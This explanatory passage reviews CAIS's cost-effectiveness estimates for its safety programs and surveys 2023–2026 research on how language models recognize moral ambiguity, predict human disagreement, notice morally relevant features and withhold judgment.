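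CAIS was modeling its own programs, and its staff supplied or adjusted many of the inputs, including how relevant each topic is to safety, so it had an obvious interest in the answer. It was candid about the model's weaknesses, describing most of the assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and writing that plausible views about relevance could change the results more than a thousandfold. In its introduction to the model, CAIS also cautioned that it did not necessarily endorse all the numbers. The ranking of the three programs is a useful record of what CAIS believed in 2023, but it is not evidence that a social event does 74 times as much good per dollar as a contest.

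Tracking participants' later work would give better evidence. CAIS suggested comparing their research records before and after a program with those of similar people who did not take part. For the trojan contests, this would mean checking whether the 70 teams that submitted entries in 2022 went on to publish more safety research than comparable teams that never entered. No such study seems to exist, so the available figures show that the contests attracted entrants and produced good solutions, but not how many people stayed in the field.

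The model includes no estimate for the moral uncertainty competition, and any estimate would depend heavily on how relevant CAIS considered the topic. A hypothetical $50,000 prize for work on power aversion, meaning AI systems that avoid seeking power, came out at 9,900 research years per $1 million, about 25 times the figure for the Trojan Detection Challenge. The prize would have offered $15,000 less in awards than the challenge, but almost all of the difference between the two estimates came from CAIS's judgment that power aversion was ten times as relevant to safety as trojans.

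## How well models have recognized moral ambiguity since 2023

Research on moral ambiguity continued after May 2023, when the competition's first round was due to close, but no source describes the later studies as competition entries. These studies test three abilities that are easy to confuse. If a manager asks an AI agent to choose ten employees to lay off, for example, the agent first has to notice that the choice raises a moral question as well as a financial one. It then has to notice that people disagree about the moral question, for instance about whether long service should count for more than having young children. Finally, it has to act cautiously, perhaps by handing the decision back to the manager.

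### Confidence in ambiguous cases

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The other 680 are high-ambiguity, meaning that neither action is clearly better. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life. The team wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand and used a language model to produce more like them, so "high-ambiguity" reflects their design, not measured disagreement among people.

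Many of the models were available only through services that didn't reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so the team estimated those probabilities by asking each question repeatedly. It phrased each question in six ways (three wordings, each with the actions in both orders) and asked each version of an ambiguous question ten times. If a model chose the first action in 48 of the 60 answers, that action's estimated probability was 0.8. The team measured the model's uncertainty by entropy, which for two actions with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It equals 1 for an even split, about 0.72 for an 80–20 split, and 0 if the model always makes the same choice.

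A model can split its answers evenly between two actions without being uncertain about the case. If it always picks whichever action comes first, it will choose each one half the time, because the order varies. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy separately for each version of the question, which is 0 for such a model. Some small OpenAI models looked uncertain even in clear scenarios, largely because their answers depended on the wording or order.

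Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were unsure in the ambiguous ones. But seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, had clear preferences in most ambiguous scenarios, with splits averaging about 80–20. The choices of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models were strongly correlated, at 0.75 or more for every pair. All four strongly favored refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had caused this, but did not test it.

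This is a problem for a detector that treats a model's low confidence as a sign of ambiguity. The confident models were among the largest in their families, so the method could have become less accurate as models improved. Flagging cases where several models disagreed would not have helped much with these four.

The confident models may still have recognized that the cases were contested, since the survey required only a choice. When some models declined to answer, the team told them not to decline, so the results also don't measure caution.

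### Training models to predict disagreement

A more direct approach is to train a model on the spread of people's judgments. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest based on this approach, the second edition of the Learning with Disagreements task. Annotators had labeled the tweets and chatbot conversations in its four datasets for hate speech, sexism, abuse or offensiveness. The datasets contain no moral dilemmas, but people disagree about these labels too.

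Entrants had to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. The organizers scored these predictions mainly by cross-entropy, where lower is better. More than 130 teams registered and about 30 submitted predictions. The first edition had attracted very few entries, perhaps because its baselines were too hard to beat, so this time the organizers chose a simple baseline that put all its probability on the most common label.

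| Dataset | Items | Items with unanimous labels | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Brexit and immigration | 1,120 | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 |
| Arabic tweets | 943 | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 4,050 | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 |
| English tweets on three topics | 10,753 | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 |

The baseline makes the entries look better than they were. Predicting an even split for every item would score 0.693 (lower is better), assuming the usual natural logarithms, and several teams scored worse than that on at least one dataset. The best teams scored well below 0.693. Scores can't be compared across datasets, because the lowest possible score depends on how much the annotators disagree.

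Leonardelli and colleagues also checked how often the 14 best systems picked the majority label. On items where annotators were close to evenly split, the systems were wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. One changed vote can reverse such a narrow majority, so this error rate is only a weak criticism of the systems.

The Brexit tweets also show that an even split among annotators can reflect a consistent difference between groups. Three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three were a control group. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. Systems that used information about the annotators generally did better, which suggests that an ambiguity detector should try to predict who disagrees as well as how many people do.

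*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* applied similar training to moral judgments from SCRUPLES. It used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and compared the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no" with people's votes. In the dilemmas, the models had to identify the less ethical of two actions. For the longer anecdotes, the study reduced the forum's five verdicts to "right" and "wrong". The table gives the cross-entropy before and after training.

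| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Every score improved, but on the dilemmas two of the three trained models were still slightly worse than 0.693, the score a forecaster would get by predicting an even split without reading them. A second measure, based on the Dirichlet distribution that Lourie and colleagues had used, improved more, by 24% to 32% on the anecdotes. According to the study, older BERT and RoBERTa models still had better cross-entropy than all three trained models.

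The errors were sometimes extreme. One dilemma compared posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend for his distrust. Before training, Mistral gave a 95% probability that the piano post was less ethical, but only 20% of people agreed. GPT-4o, which the study used for comparison without further training, gave one of the two answers a probability of about 90%, regardless of the dilemma.

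### Noticing what is morally relevant

Recent models seem good at noticing moral content in text. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums. The models typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators and missed moral content far less often than people did. But they had been asked to look for it, whereas the agent choosing employees to lay off would have to notice the moral question while doing something else.

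*Discerning What Matters* found a greater weakness. It tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two experiments, each with 12 scenarios and nearly 600 non-experts who compared pairs of answers. On scenarios from earlier research, four of the models identified morally relevant features better than laypeople, and none did worse. The second experiment used new scenarios with less morally loaded language and with the relevant features buried among irrelevant details. On these, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did significantly worse than laypeople.

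The differences were modest. Claude's coefficient of −0.35 implies that its answer would beat the layperson's about 41% of the time, and DeepSeek's −0.14 implies about 47%. The comparison favored people, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople, so the judges may have been responding partly to style.

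In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether material with no bearing on a moral question affects models' responses. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but morally irrelevant. They placed the stories before scenarios from three datasets, including the one Scherrer and colleagues had built. The models were Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1.

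For Llama, an unpleasant story lowered the average probability of the morally better action by more than 30%, even in clear scenarios. Much of this drop seems to have come from adding any story at all, because the largest drop compared with a neutral story was only about 10%. Three of the models were very small. GPT-4.1 was less affected, and most of the effects on its judgments of other people's behavior were not statistically significant. In tests on clear scenarios, letting models reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. A detector based on confidence could therefore wrongly flag a clear case as ambiguous because the user had just mentioned a foul smell.

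Larger and newer models look better on this kind of test. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, first with each scenario alone and then with irrelevant details, the distracting stories from Shaw and colleagues, or an unrelated chat history added. A separate program compared the two lists by matching each feature to the one closest in meaning in the other list and averaging the similarities.

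The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but their overall content changed little. In several conditions, Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny older model, scored near or below the level for unrelated scenarios, so the test can detect failure.

The average match score may not detect the failures that matter most. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean scenario, and nine have a match of 0.86 in the noisy version. The tenth, perhaps the only one that makes the case hard, is missing, and its nearest match is 0.60. The average is still 0.83. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could score well by giving the same generic list every time. The result makes the earlier finding about buried features look less worrying for current models but doesn't directly overturn it, because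 the new study did not compare the lists with people's answers.

### Noticing disagreement

There is less evidence of progress on recognizing that a case is contested. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, with an average of 32 human judgments each. They asked each of ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. For the GPT models, which included o1 and o3-mini, the average gap was 0.25. It was small when people nearly all agreed, but rose to about 0.34 when they were close to evenly split. In an evenly split case, a gap of 0.34 means the model gives the same verdict about 84% of the time, much like the confident models of 2023.

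Combining several models narrowed the gap only slightly. Prompting models with values that people tend to mention on the topic helped more, improving alignment by 64%. Models may therefore be able to represent more disagreement than they do by default. Russo and colleagues measured how much the models' own verdicts varied and did not ask them what share of people would find an act acceptable. That question would be a fairer test of whether a model can identify contested cases.

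A model's inconsistency contains some useful information. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas and nearly 30,000 altered versions. Changes to the text were more likely to reverse a model's verdict when that verdict had varied between repeated runs of the original. Pairs of models agreed on 71% of verdicts on average, so disagreement between models might be a more useful sign of ambiguity than it was in 2023. However, models may give inconsistent verdicts on cases where people agree, as with the paperclip sentence in ETHICS.

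*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes the ambiguity of its scenarios as given and tests how well models reason about them. It contains 1,000 scenarios, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the models' reasoning. CAIS is one of the ten institutions listed for the paper's authors, so it was still involved in research on moral ambiguity three years after announcing the competition.

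Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 for a critically harmful feature to +3 for a critically important one. Another language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets. Reasoning that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, the maximum. The criteria don't require a particular verdict. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A good argument of about 500 words can therefore score well below the maximum.

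*MoReBench: Evaluating AI Moral Reasoning* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The models met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those about weighing competing considerations. In a scenario about a chess tutor whose students rely on it too heavily, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the harm to their learning but not the risk that less help would hurt them in an upcoming tournament. GPT-5 mini stated the trade-off and suggested gradually reducing the tutor's help according to need.

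On MoReBench, the largest models in a family did not consistently beat mid-sized ones, and scores correlated little with performance in mathematics or coding. This could be partly because only visible reasoning can be graded. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a capable model may weigh considerations without writing them all down. Since every scenario in the benchmark is ambiguous, the scores also don't measure whether a model can tell ambiguous cases from clear ones.

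### Acting with caution

Few researchers have tested whether models withhold judgment when they should. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 evaluations of moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information, and only two put models in situations where their choices affected what happened next.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested how models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given the patients' ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models could also choose to flip a coin. In almost every scenario, people sometimes chose the coin flip, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people.

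Because a coin flip still gives someone the kidney without further thought, Dickerson and colleagues also tried other options, including "I need more information", which is closer to what CAIS had in mind. Models rarely chose that either when they could simply pick a patient. Yet in *Discerning What Matters*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 had all done better than laypeople when asked to name further information that would help with a standard scenario.

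Training made models express indecision more often, but often in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. More than 60% of the trained models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people differ in their decisions and the models were given only the patients' details. The best of the four matched 66% of the human decisions, about the same as a small neural network trained from scratch on the same data.
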